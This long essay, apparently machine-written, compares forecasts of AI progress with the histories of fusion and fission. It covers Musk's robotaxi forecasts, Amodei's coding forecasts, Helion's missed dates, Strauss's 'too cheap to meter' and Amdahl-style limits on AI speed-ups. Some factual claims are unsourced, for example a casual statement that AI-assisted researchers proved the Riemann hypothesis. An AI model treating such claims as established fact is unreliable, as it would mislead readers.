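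Driverless taxis did arrive in 2020, but from a different company. That October, Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened its driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. A forecast of "the first driverless taxis by 2020" would have been right, but Musk forecast a million of them from one company, working almost anywhere. People who dismissed the whole idea because of his record would also have been wrong.

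Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 is vaguer, but it failed by the most detailed measure available. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, released in 2025, at 57 percent of the level of a well-educated adult.

The most disputed forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, he said he expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. He also said that people would still have to decide what a program should do and make the main design choices.

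In October 2025 Amodei said the first part had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. It had not come true across the industry as a whole. Google's chief executive said that same month that AI generated nearly half of the company's code, and Google was better placed than most. The second part had not come true by March 2026, but it is hard to call flatly wrong because Amodei had said "may". Seven months later AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That last figure is consistent with Amodei's forecast, which was about who would write the code. He expected people to go on directing it.

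Amodei was therefore too early, probably by a year or two, about a change that did happen quickly, which is a far smaller error than Musk's or Helion's. One of his earlier forecasts turned out better. In August 2023 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. By 2026 the leading chatbots could arguably do that, though they still made mistakes that such a person would not.

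The dates that AI companies have announced for AGI have not arrived yet. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, collects several from around 2025. Amodei was "confident" of very powerful capabilities within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, forecast AGI in three to five. These forecasts don't conflict, because Amodei usually means AI that is better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, while Hassabis means a system with every cognitive ability people have. DeepMind's founders thought in 2010 that their project would take about twenty years, which gives 2030, so the slippage rate of Hassabis's forecast over sixteen years is close to 0, and no fusion forecast has stayed the same for that long.

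Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been less precise. In a September 2024 essay Altman thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days end in March 2030 and three thousand in December 2032, but "a few" could mean more. The claim that OpenAI "knows how to build AGI" has no date. In October 2025 Altman announced two dated internal goals, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, adding that the company might totally fail to meet them. The first goal is now due. OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them in October, which doesn't settle whether they are equivalent to a research intern.

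### Why the early date pays

Fusion start-ups find it hard to raise money without a clear route to revenue, as TechSpot points out, and a date is the simplest way to describe one. Staff are more likely to join a company that expects to succeed within their careers, and customers want to know when delivery starts. The company gets these benefits when it announces the date, while any penalty for missing it comes years later, if at all.

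Helion's case shows that missing an announced date can do little harm to a company's finances. Helion announced its 2024 date together with a $500 million funding round, and the date passed without net electricity. Investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in January 2025, weeks after the deadline, and at $15.5 billion after a further round in June 2026. A week after Neuhauser reported the softened wording, Helion added $35 million to that round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). In October the US government planned to invest another $175 million, the Commerce Department's largest commitment so far to a single fusion company (Stenlund, 2026, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*).

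These investors may be acting sensibly, because a company with a 10 percent chance of building the first fusion power station could be worth billions even if its dates are always wrong. Their investment is therefore evidence that they think success is possible, but weak evidence of when it will happen.

Altman connects the fusion and AI industries. He has backed Helion since 2015 and put in more than $375 million. In 2022 he predicted that by 2024 the company would "resolve all questions needed to design a mass-producible fusion generator". He chaired Helion at the time and could presumably see its unpublished results, but the forecast still failed. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that fusion was going to work.

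Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 because OpenAI and Helion were exploring a partnership, but he kept a financial interest and promised to stay out of the negotiations, according to Lamba (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* described him as the largest individual investor, and Stenlund still listed him as a part-owner in October.

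The terms under discussion in March would have given OpenAI an initial 12.5 percent of Helion's output, equivalent to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Five gigawatts is the output of 100 plants like the one Helion is building for Microsoft, which may not reach full power until 2030. If 5 gigawatts were 12.5 percent of Helion's output, the company would need 800 such plants by 2030. The figures came from one unnamed person, and neither company has confirmed them. Still, they show how one company's AI forecast can support another's fusion forecast. Helion would build that many plants only if a customer wanted that much electricity, and OpenAI would want it only if demand for AI kept growing very fast.

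### What insiders can see

The best reason to listen to company leaders is that they know about results months before anyone else, because AI companies test models long before releasing them. In July 2025, people at the leading laboratories knew how close their systems were to a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, while the outside experts who had given it an 8.6 percent chance in 2022 could only guess. Someone who has just watched an unreleased model do a task is not really forecasting when they say the public will see it within a year.

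This advantage shrinks as forecasts look further ahead. An unreleased model is good evidence about next year's products but much weaker evidence about products in 2030, which depend on models nobody has trained and money nobody has raised. In 2014 and 2021, Helion's leaders knew things about their plasma that outsiders did not, and both times they were wrong about what would happen three years later.

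In two surveys that Anthropic published on 16 October 2026 in *The AI expectations gap*, 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of US adults. The two groups, polled in August, largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The groups agree about how good AI is now but seem to disagree about how fast it will improve. This makes it less likely that they differ because the public hadn't noticed how good AI was. The staff may be right about the pace because they watch each new model arrive and see the results of experiments that will shape the next one.

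But the same gap would appear even if the staff had no special knowledge. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who lose faith are more likely to leave. A survey of Helion's staff would not include Slough. Employees who own shares also have a reason to hope, and Anthropic was about three months from selling its stock to the public when it surveyed them. Finally, 91 percent of people expecting an event does not mean it has a 91 percent chance of happening. If every employee thought the chance was 60 percent, they could all truthfully say they expected it.

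Anthropic could separate these explanations by asking its staff to forecast events due within six months and scoring their answers against those of outside forecasters. If employees with access to unreleased models did much better than outsiders, and better than colleagues without access, that would show the access helps them forecast. A single survey about 2030 can't show this. The public's answers may also have changed since August, because in November researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result at least as important as most discoveries that win Nobel Prizes.

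### Which dates deserve weight

How much an announcement should change anyone's mind depends on whether the company would have made it anyway. Let p be the chance, before the announcement, that the company will be ready by a certain date. Let a be the chance that it announces the date if it is going to be ready, and b the chance that it announces the date if it is not. After the announcement the chance becomes

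p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose p is 20 percent. If announcing a date carries no penalty and attracts investors, a might be 0.9 and b 0.7, and the chance rises only to 24 percent. If the company must instead sign a contract that would hurt it badly if it failed, fewer companies would sign, and unready ones would be especially reluctant. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.1, the chance rises to 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but the larger rise comes entirely from the drop in b, the willingness of unready companies to name a date.

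This suggests giving more weight to dates that are near, concern events outsiders can measure, and would harm the speaker if missed. The forecasts above are a rough test of this idea.

| Forecast | Time allowed | Measurable event? | Cost of missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth's magnet | 3 years | Yes | Harder to raise money for SPARC | Met |
| Helion's net electricity | 3 years | Yes | Up to $1.7 billion of extra funding | Missed |
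| Musk's million robotaxis | 1 year | Yes | Little | Missed |
| Amodei's 90 percent of code | 6 months | Partly | Little | Missed, except at some companies |
| Helion's plant for Microsoft | 5 years | Less so since 2026 | Contract penalties | Not yet due |
| Altman's few thousand days | 5 years or more | No | None | Not yet due |

The test had limited success on these forecasts. Musk's robotaxi forecast was near-term, and the cars were easy to count. He owned a great deal of Tesla stock, but that gave him a reason to make the forecast, since Tesla was already selling a package called Full Self-Driving. Having money at stake helps only if the speaker loses it by being wrong. Helion's 2024 date met that condition better, because its investors had tied as much as $1.7 billion to performance milestones, but Helion still missed it. The prospect of losing money makes people more careful, but it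 doesn't solve the technical problems.

Commonwealth's $1.8 billion round is a better model for investors. Shankland writes that the successful magnet test unlocked the money, so the company was paid for a result. Anyone judging the company's later dates can also start from that record. Commonwealth's date for starting SPARC has slipped at 0.2 to 0.4 years per year. If its first plant is due around 2032 and slips at 0.3, the six years remaining become

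6 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 8.6

and the plant arrives around 2035. This is probably still too early, because the harder steps come last, but it is already closer to Cowley's late 2030s than to the company's date.

Helion's contract with Microsoft looks like the strongest commitment in private fusion. In The Hill's *In historic first, Microsoft signs deal to buy fusion power by 2028*, a Helion spokesperson called it firm and said the company would face financial penalties if it missed the deadline for "putting power on the grid". But in 2026 Siebens described the requirement as being connected to the grid and beginning operations by the end of 2028. Neither company has made clear whether that includes supplying electricity. If it doesn't, Helion could meet the deadline without generating any power for Microsoft, and the penalties would be much weaker evidence.

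OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is soon enough for people to check the result, but the goal has no contract behind it and no agreed test. OpenAI could set a test now by publishing the tasks the system must complete, how often it must succeed, and who will judge the results.

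## Why was atomic power never too cheap to meter, and could AI disappoint in the same way?

A technology can arrive on schedule and still disappoint, as fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium, did. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the first American nuclear power station reached full power fifteen years later, in December 1957, according to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994). No fusion programme has come close to that pace. But people mostly remember fission for a forecast about its price.

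### Did Strauss mean fission or fusion?

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told the National Association of Science Writers in New York that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he looked forward to effortless travel, much longer lives and an end to famine.

Strauss did not name the source of this energy, and the nuclear industry later argued that he meant fusion. A trade group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, made the fullest case in 1980, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. Strauss was keen on the AEC's fusion research but could not have mentioned it openly because it was still secret.

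In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, checked this theory against Strauss's papers and found no evidence for it. Staff suggestions for the speech reflected issues then current in the civilian reactor programme, and the speech dealt with the discovery and economics of fission. Just before the famous line, Strauss quoted the head of the AEC's reactor division, who expected industrial atomic power in "5 to 15 years depending on the vigor of the development effort".

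Two weeks earlier, Strauss had received a classified memo about the event, Allardice's *National Association of Science Writers Address* (1954). In it, Allardice urged him to explain radioactive fallout and did not mention fusion power, although he could have discussed it in a classified memo. This is weak evidence, since the memo was mostly about fallout.

Several days after the speech, reporters on the radio programme *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the phrase and about "commercial power from atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to meter, as water already was. Strauss, who died in 1974, said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it.

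Strauss was far more cautious about fusion. When he revealed the American programme at Geneva in August 1955, he stressed that it was a "very" long-range prospect. *Harnessing H-Power* (1955), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes him calling the problem "unprecedented in difficulty", and he would not predict when scientists would solve it. That same week, Bhabha gave his forecast of twenty years. *Time* reported that Strauss also expected uranium to be the standard reactor fuel for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough. He almost certainly meant fission when he said "too cheap to meter", because otherwise he would have had to be confident about fusion while it was secret and doubtful as soon as he could discuss it.

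Strauss's forecast also had no firm date. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, defends him but prints his sentences in a different order, which makes cheap power seem due in "about fifteen short years". In the NRC's version, the fifteen years come before the forecast and appear to describe what scientists had achieved since the discovery of fission.

The power industry rejected the phrase "too cheap to meter" at once. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", and the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make electricity costs harder to explain to customers. Before 1954, utilities had no interest in investing in nuclear power because it looked expensive and coal was cheap, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*. Months before the speech, the AEC had told Congress only that reactors might eventually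 cost about the same as conventional plants. Strauss had warned his audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions" and that he was speaking for himself, but few people remembered the warning.

### What free fuel saves

The utilities' objection was a matter of arithmetic. If fuel is a share f of the cost of electricity, then making the fuel free changes the cost to

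new cost = old cost × (1 − f)

so the saving can never be more than f. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated what electricity from new plants would cost, including the cost of building them. The last two columns apply the formula to its figures.

| New plant | Cost per megawatt-hour | Fuel cost | f | Cost if fuel were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
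| Nuclear | $72 | $8 | 11% | $64 |
| Coal | $55 | $16 | 29% | $39 |
| Natural gas | $57 | $40 | 70% | $17 |

Even with free fuel, a nuclear plant would have produced more expensive electricity than a coal plant, including the cost of the coal. Free fuel would have cut household bills by a smaller percentage than generation costs, because bills also pay for wires, repairs and offices. If generation makes up 40 percent of a bill, as Terzic assumes, free nuclear fuel would take about $4.40 off a $100 bill.

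Terzic argues that Strauss was nearly right, because "too cheap to meter" does not mean free. New York homes had no water meters in 1954, and customers paid a flat charge. If nuclear fuel came to about 2 percent of a retail bill and metering cost about as much, a utility could sensibly drop the meters and charge everyone the same. But customers without meters have no financial reason to save power, and the more they use at the busiest hour, the more plants the utility must build. New York began installing water meters in the 1980s to save water. Even if Terzic is right about the meters, bills would be almost as large as before, which is not what Strauss's audience thought he was promising.

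### Why nuclear plants cost more each year

Most of the cost of nuclear electricity is the cost of building the plant. In the CBO's estimates, doubling the construction cost raises the price from $72 to $121, about six times as much as free fuel would lower it. The CBO also found that 75 American plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the utilities' first estimates.

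Gielecki and Hewlett, economists at the US Energy Information Administration, show how cost estimates for the same 75 plants changed during construction. The figures are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

| Construction began | First estimate | Estimate at 90% complete | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 583 | 623 |
| 1968–69 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 |
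| 1972–73 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 |
| 1974–75 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 |

Utilities learned from their mistakes, but too slowly. They first estimated that plants begun in 1974 and 1975 would cost $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly what plants begun eight years earlier had actually cost. The newer plants ended up costing nearly four times that. Even when a plant was 90 percent complete, its final cost exceeded the estimate by about 14 percent on average.

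Gielecki and Hewlett give several reasons why atomic power never became too cheap to meter. Manufacturers moved to large plants before they had much experience with small ones. Most reactors were custom designs, so lessons from one plant did not transfer easily to others. Construction also took so long that engineers had often started the next plants before they could learn from the earlier ones. After accidents at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators required expensive changes to plants already under construction.

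The plants also became expensive to run. They employed 150 people on average in 1977 and over 1,000 by 1990. In 1978 a typical plant with one reactor had one employee overseeing the work for every 23 doing it, but by 1990 the two groups were nearly equal in size. In 1985 nuclear plants were still much cheaper to run than plants burning coal, oil or gas. By 1992 the two kinds cost about the same to run, at 2.2 and 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear fuel had stayed cheap, as supporters of nuclear power had predicted.

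### Forecasts of a thousand reactors

Officials also misjudged how many reactors the country would build. The table compares their forecasts of American nuclear capacity, in gigawatts, with the official figures in *Nuclear Power Plants*, a table of US statistics. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.

| Made in | Forecaster | For the year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | AEC | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
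| 1967 | AEC | 1980 | about 80 | 52 |
| 1974 | AEC (low case) | 1985 | 230 | 79 |
| 1972 | AEC | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| 1974 | AEC (low case) | 2000 | 850 | 98 |
| 1975 | ERDA (low case) | 2000 | 625 | 98 |

The 1974 and 1975 figures come from an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report. Officials' 1962 forecast was too low. Orders then rose sharply, averaging 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, and officials predicted that the boom would last until the end of the century. Their lowest forecast in 1972 was more than eight times too high.

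Forecasts of nuclear capacity usually began with a forecast of total electricity use, according to Lane's *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000* (1977). Most of those forecasts extended past growth in some way. Some forecasters relied on expert consensus instead, but Lane remarked that the experts "presumably also used an extrapolation method".

Demand for electricity grew 8.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, and 2.9 percent a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, these rates give

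1.083²⁷ ≈ 8.6 and 1.029²⁷ ≈ 2.2

A forecaster who assumed the old growth would last would therefore have expected about four times as much demand in 2000 as one who foresaw the slowdown. Measured in doublings, that difference could account for about two-thirds of the 1972 forecast's miss at the low end and about half at the high end. Rising costs explain much of the rest, because they led utilities to choose other kinds of power plants.

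Firm orders were also a poor guide to how much nuclear capacity would be built. At the end of 1974 American utilities had 232 gigawatts running, under construction or on order. In 2000 they had 98, because they had cancelled many of the orders. Plans for AI data centres in 2030 deserve similar caution, because the companies announcing them have also assumed that a boom will continue.

Fission was still a success by most standards. It supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2000. Output tripled between 1980 and 2000, although capacity did not quite double, because operators learned to keep their plants running 88 percent of the time instead of 56 percent. Forecasters were right that fission power would work but wrong about its price and growth.

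### The same arithmetic applied to AI

The formula for free fuel has a counterpart for AI. Suppose a process takes a time T, and AI makes a share s of it free and instant. The rest still takes (1 − s) × T, so the whole process speeds up by

T / ((1 − s) × T) = 1 / (1 − s)

Computer engineers know the general form as Amdahl's law. If s is 0.5, the process runs at most twice as fast, however good the AI is. If s is 0.9, it runs at most ten times as fast. AI that is merely ten times faster than people on its share, instead of instant, does less well:

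| Share of the process done by AI (s) | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (nuclear fuel's share of cost) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |

In July 2025 Sam Altman said that programmers reported being ten times more productive and scientists two or three times, according to Fortune (2025). For a programmer's whole job to go ten times faster, AI would have to take over at least 90 percent of it. If writing code fills 40 percent of the working week and the rest goes to deciding what to build, checking it and talking to colleagues, AI that writes code instantly would make the programmer about 1.7 times as productive. The reports may well be accurate for particular tasks, such as Altman's example of a job that used to take an expert days and took AI five minutes.

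The formula also shows how much work AI would have to take over to meet some definitions of transformative AI. Suppose automation alone had to raise economic growth from 3 percent a year to 30 percent for twenty years. Output would end up about 105 times larger than it would have been at 3 percent, so AI would have to take over about 99 percent of the work. If AI took over half the work, output would end up only twice as large as it would have been at 3 percent, but that would still add about 3.6 percentage points to growth each year.

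But s is not fixed. Nuclear fuel could never be more than a small part of the cost of a power station, whereas AI has taken over more kinds of work each year. The same increase in s also adds more speed when s is already high. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the speed, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. If AI can do every step, the limit disappears.

People can also change the process by dropping a slow step, running it alongside others or finding a better way to do it, perhaps with AI's help. Buyers may switch to products that don't need the slow step. The formula gives the limit only for a process that stays as it is, and the interesting disagreement about AI is over how quickly organisations will change theirs.

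### Intelligence on a meter

AI companies have revived Strauss's phrase. Altman said in July 2025 that it looked as if the industry was "about to deliver on 'intelligence too cheap to meter'". He said that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years, which would be at least 100,000-fold in total. That February, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, he had written that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

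In Altman's main example, prices fell even faster. The price per token, the small chunk of text by which companies charge for AI, dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, or roughly thirtyfold a year. One pair of models can be an unusually favourable case, and Altman was selling the product. Still, even a much slower decline would be the opposite of what happened to nuclear plants, whose costs more than tripled in ten years.

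Better hardware can explain only a small part of a tenfold fall in price over a year. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, which leaves a factor of nearly seven to come from smaller models, better software, fuller use of the chips and thinner profits. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that one of the company's models helped rewrite the software that runs its models, cutting the cost of serving them by 20 percent. It would take about ten cuts of that size to make a service ten times cheaper.

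AI companies cannot keep lowering prices indefinitely by accepting thinner profits. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported that competition had pushed AI companies to price aggressively, and that OpenAI would probably burn through $14 billion that year. If investors are covering part of the cost, today's prices understate it, much as the prices of the first commercial reactors did. Manufacturers sold those reactors to utilities at fixed prices and absorbed large losses.

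Axios, citing the expense-tracking firm Ramp, reports that companies' total spending on AI was rising while prices fell. Use has grown faster than prices have fallen. The heaviest user inside OpenAI now uses about 100 billion tokens a month, up from about 100,000 a little over six years ago, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That is a rise of about tenfold a year, which would cancel out a tenfold yearly fall in price.

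Most people want the newest model rather than last year's level of intelligence at a tenth of the price. A single answer from an older chatbot may cost almost nothing, but an agent that works for hours reads and writes enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days.

Many ordinary users already have unmetered AI, since they pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. For heavy users, the industry is moving toward metering. In March 2026 Altman told an infrastructure conference that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like electricity or water (Tech Newsday, *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter*, 2026). He still wants AI to be too cheap to meter, but admits that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy (Windows Central, *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*).

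Altman said that cost had gone from an issue that never came up at the start of the year to "a huge issue", and he described clients who had spent their whole AI budget for 2026 in the first quarter, Tom's Hardware reported. Companies are using AI more than they planned to, which is evidence of fast adoption but poor evidence that AI is already replacing their staff. A company that had saved much of its wage bill would probably not be alarmed by what it spent on tokens, unless the savings and the spending fell in different departments' budgets.

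AI could therefore disappoint in one of the ways that fission did. The price of a token, which gets most of the attention, could keep falling rapidly while the cost of useful work falls much more slowly, because people still have to check the work. Nuclear plants ended up with nearly as many employees overseeing the work as doing it. At Google DeepMind, people are still involved in most code changes.

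### Do institutions set the pace?

The best-known case for a slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, rather than as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

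Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Their main example is medicine, where a new drug has to go through years of clinical trials, although many people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly.

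Suppose a drug takes ten years, three to discover and seven to test and approve. Instant discovery (s = 0.3) cuts the total to seven years, a speed-up of 1.4. If regulators also halve the testing time, the total falls to three and a half years, a speed-up of nearly three. Halving the testing time without AI would give a speed-up of only 1.5. Better AI therefore makes reform of the slow steps more valuable, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want research on questions such as whether computer simulations could replace some trials. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed almost as strongly as people who ignore institutions.

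Others expect AI to overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism, a label few of its holders would choose, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. Some of those leaders predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. To fit a century into ten years, AI would have to cut the time that progress takes, including trials, approvals and construction, by at least 90 percent, and to fit it into five, by 95 percent.

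That claim is demanding but not absurd. AI could design trials that need fewer patients, run many more projects at once, or help new companies replace old ones that refuse to change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published this year, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not show the essay is wrong. The stronger objection is that the slow steps are slow partly because people do them. If AI did those steps better than people, and voters and regulators allowed it to, s would rise towards 1 and the limit would rise too.

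Both conditions matter, and the first is still some way off. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap is growing between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When their project had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues had a reason to stress the gap, because they were announcing a new research organisation based on this view, but METR's November tests found a similar weakness in judgement.

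AI can also be held back by a lack of permission. Kapoor and colleagues point to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. Nuclear power met similar resistance, since the public accepted reactors in general more readily than a new one nearby. But rules affect some industries far more than others. A software company needs no licence to let an agent write its code, which is probably one reason so much of the early spending has gone to coding.

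Adoption figures for 2026 fit both the view that institutions will slow AI and the view that the limits on AI will give way quickly, because a company can buy a great deal of AI without changing how it works. Reactor orders in 1973 suggested just as strongly that nuclear power was about to take over. A better test is how long whole processes take, such as getting from identifying a possible drug to selling it. If AI spending keeps climbing and those times barely change, institutions are setting the pace. If the times start to halve every few years, the limits on AI are giving way much faster than fission's did.

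## Is fusion the right comparison for AI?

People who doubt early dates for AI usually compare it with fusion, which leads them to expect it late. They need a reason to choose fusion over fission, which would lead them to expect AI to arrive but change less than promised.

### Laws, a design and money

The most direct argument for the comparison is *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where people debate the risks of advanced AI. The post, written while ITER's target date was still 2035, invites readers to guess which of the two technologies will come first.

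| | Fusion | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Scientists fully understand the physical laws | Nobody agrees on how a system will work, or whether it will |
| Design | Scientists agree that an existing design will work | Most people think existing designs will fail at any scale |
| Money | Tens of billions of dollars from a worldwide consortium | Tens of millions for the largest projects, often called too expensive |

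The author concludes that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away.

The argument rests only on the assumption that understanding, an agreed design and money all shorten the wait for a technology, so AI and fusion don't have to be alike. Fusion had all three and, in the author's view, was still at least 15 years away, so a technology with none of them should take longer.

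Several readers disagreed. One thought the forecasting record mattered too, because a technology that keeps proving easier than experts expected should arrive before one that keeps proving harder, and this reader put AI in the first group. The author answered that people had been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. The failure of early forecasts of human-level AI supports the author, though AI has lately beaten most short-range forecasts, as the reader's argument would suggest.

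Another reader objected that ITER's budget shows only that fusion is better at attracting political support, and should be compared with everything AI researchers spend on chips over a period as long as ITER's construction. The reader also denied that scientists agree tokamaks will supply useful energy. The author replied that about 99 percent of people who have studied fusion think a tokamak with a gain above 1 is possible with current technology. The two were discussing different events, since a practical magnetic fusion plant needs a gain of about 20, a tritium supply and durable walls.

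One commenter brought up Hitler's plan for a European railway with tracks three metres apart, about twice the standard width. Engineers could have built it but never did, while people now carry smartphones that no such plan foresaw. Another commenter pointed out that uncontrolled fusion has been easy since the hydrogen bomb, and suggested that AGI would be more like the bomb than the reactor because it would keep going once started. The bomb analogy doesn't suit transformative AI very well, because employers need machines that do the right thing reliably, which is much closer to running a reactor.

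### How the premises look in 2026

The premise about money has aged worst. The AI industry's capital spending in a single year is now many times ITER's total cost.

The premise about designs may have been correct, but it didn't support the conclusion. Developers made their models much larger and also changed the method, most importantly with reasoning models in 2024. Even if everyone had agreed that the old design would fail, they would not have known how soon someone would find a better one. AI developers can also test a new design within months, whereas ITER is still under construction.

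The premise about laws has held up best. Nobody can calculate from a model's size and training which jobs it will be able to do. But fusion's well-understood laws helped forecasters less than the post implies, because physicists still had to build each machine to find out how fast its plasma would lose heat.

Fusion scientists could calculate their target from the laws of physics. Estimates of the triple product that a reactor requires differ by less than a factor of two, while Cotra's estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model differ by a factor of 10^17. An AI researcher could therefore discover that transformative AI had already been possible for some time, whereas no fusion scientist in 1970 could have discovered the same about a reactor. Not knowing the rules for AI is a reason to widen the range of dates, with more chance of both early and late arrival, though the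 post counts it only as a reason for delay.

The author also guessed that fusion had less than an even chance of "positive energy" by ITER's 2035 date. The National Ignition Facility achieved this in December 2022 if the phrase means a gain above 1, but the guess may still prove right if it means positive energy from a tokamak or a power station.

With AI now far ahead on money and fusion ahead on theory, the comparison no longer points clearly either way.

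### The failures people remember

The post also leaves out how fusion became the standard comparison. People quote fusion forecasts because they failed so often and for so long. People rarely mention technologies that arrived roughly when engineers expected them, so anyone who tries to recall a similar case will mostly remember large errors.

Some of those errors were in the other direction. In 1932 John Cockcroft, who later announced ZETA's neutrons, split lithium nuclei with Ernest Walton. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to such experiments for a source of power was talking "moonshine". He was right about the reactions he knew, which used far more energy than they released. Newspaper reports of the speech provoked the physicist Leo Szilard, who soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each nucleus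 that splits releases neutrons that split others. Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction nine years after the speech.

Solar power overtook its forecasts more gradually. In 2009 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early. Like ERDA's dates for fusion, the projection was conditional, because the agency had assumed that governments would keep their existing policies. This time the change in policy helped the technology. Governments subsidised solar panels more than the agency had assumed, and the panels became very cheap.

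At least one AI forecast has succeeded. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Deep Blue beat him that year. Most other AI forecasts have done badly, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that this is because their targets were vaguer. Chess had an accepted rating that applied to both people and machines, and there is no similar measure for "human-level AI".

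Anyone can pick such examples to support their view. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that people who think long-range forecasting works list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list ones that failed badly. Collecting many forecasts before knowing how they turned out, and then checking them all, avoids this bias.

### Counting hits and misses

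A few researchers have tried to check past technology forecasts. In the largest project, a team at the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Defense Department, collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. The team could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). That 2012 study extended an earlier one of 310 forecasts, which Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published as *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*.

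Fye's team counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts of up to ten years succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and longer ones 14 percent. Numerical methods did better than opinion, and forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when.

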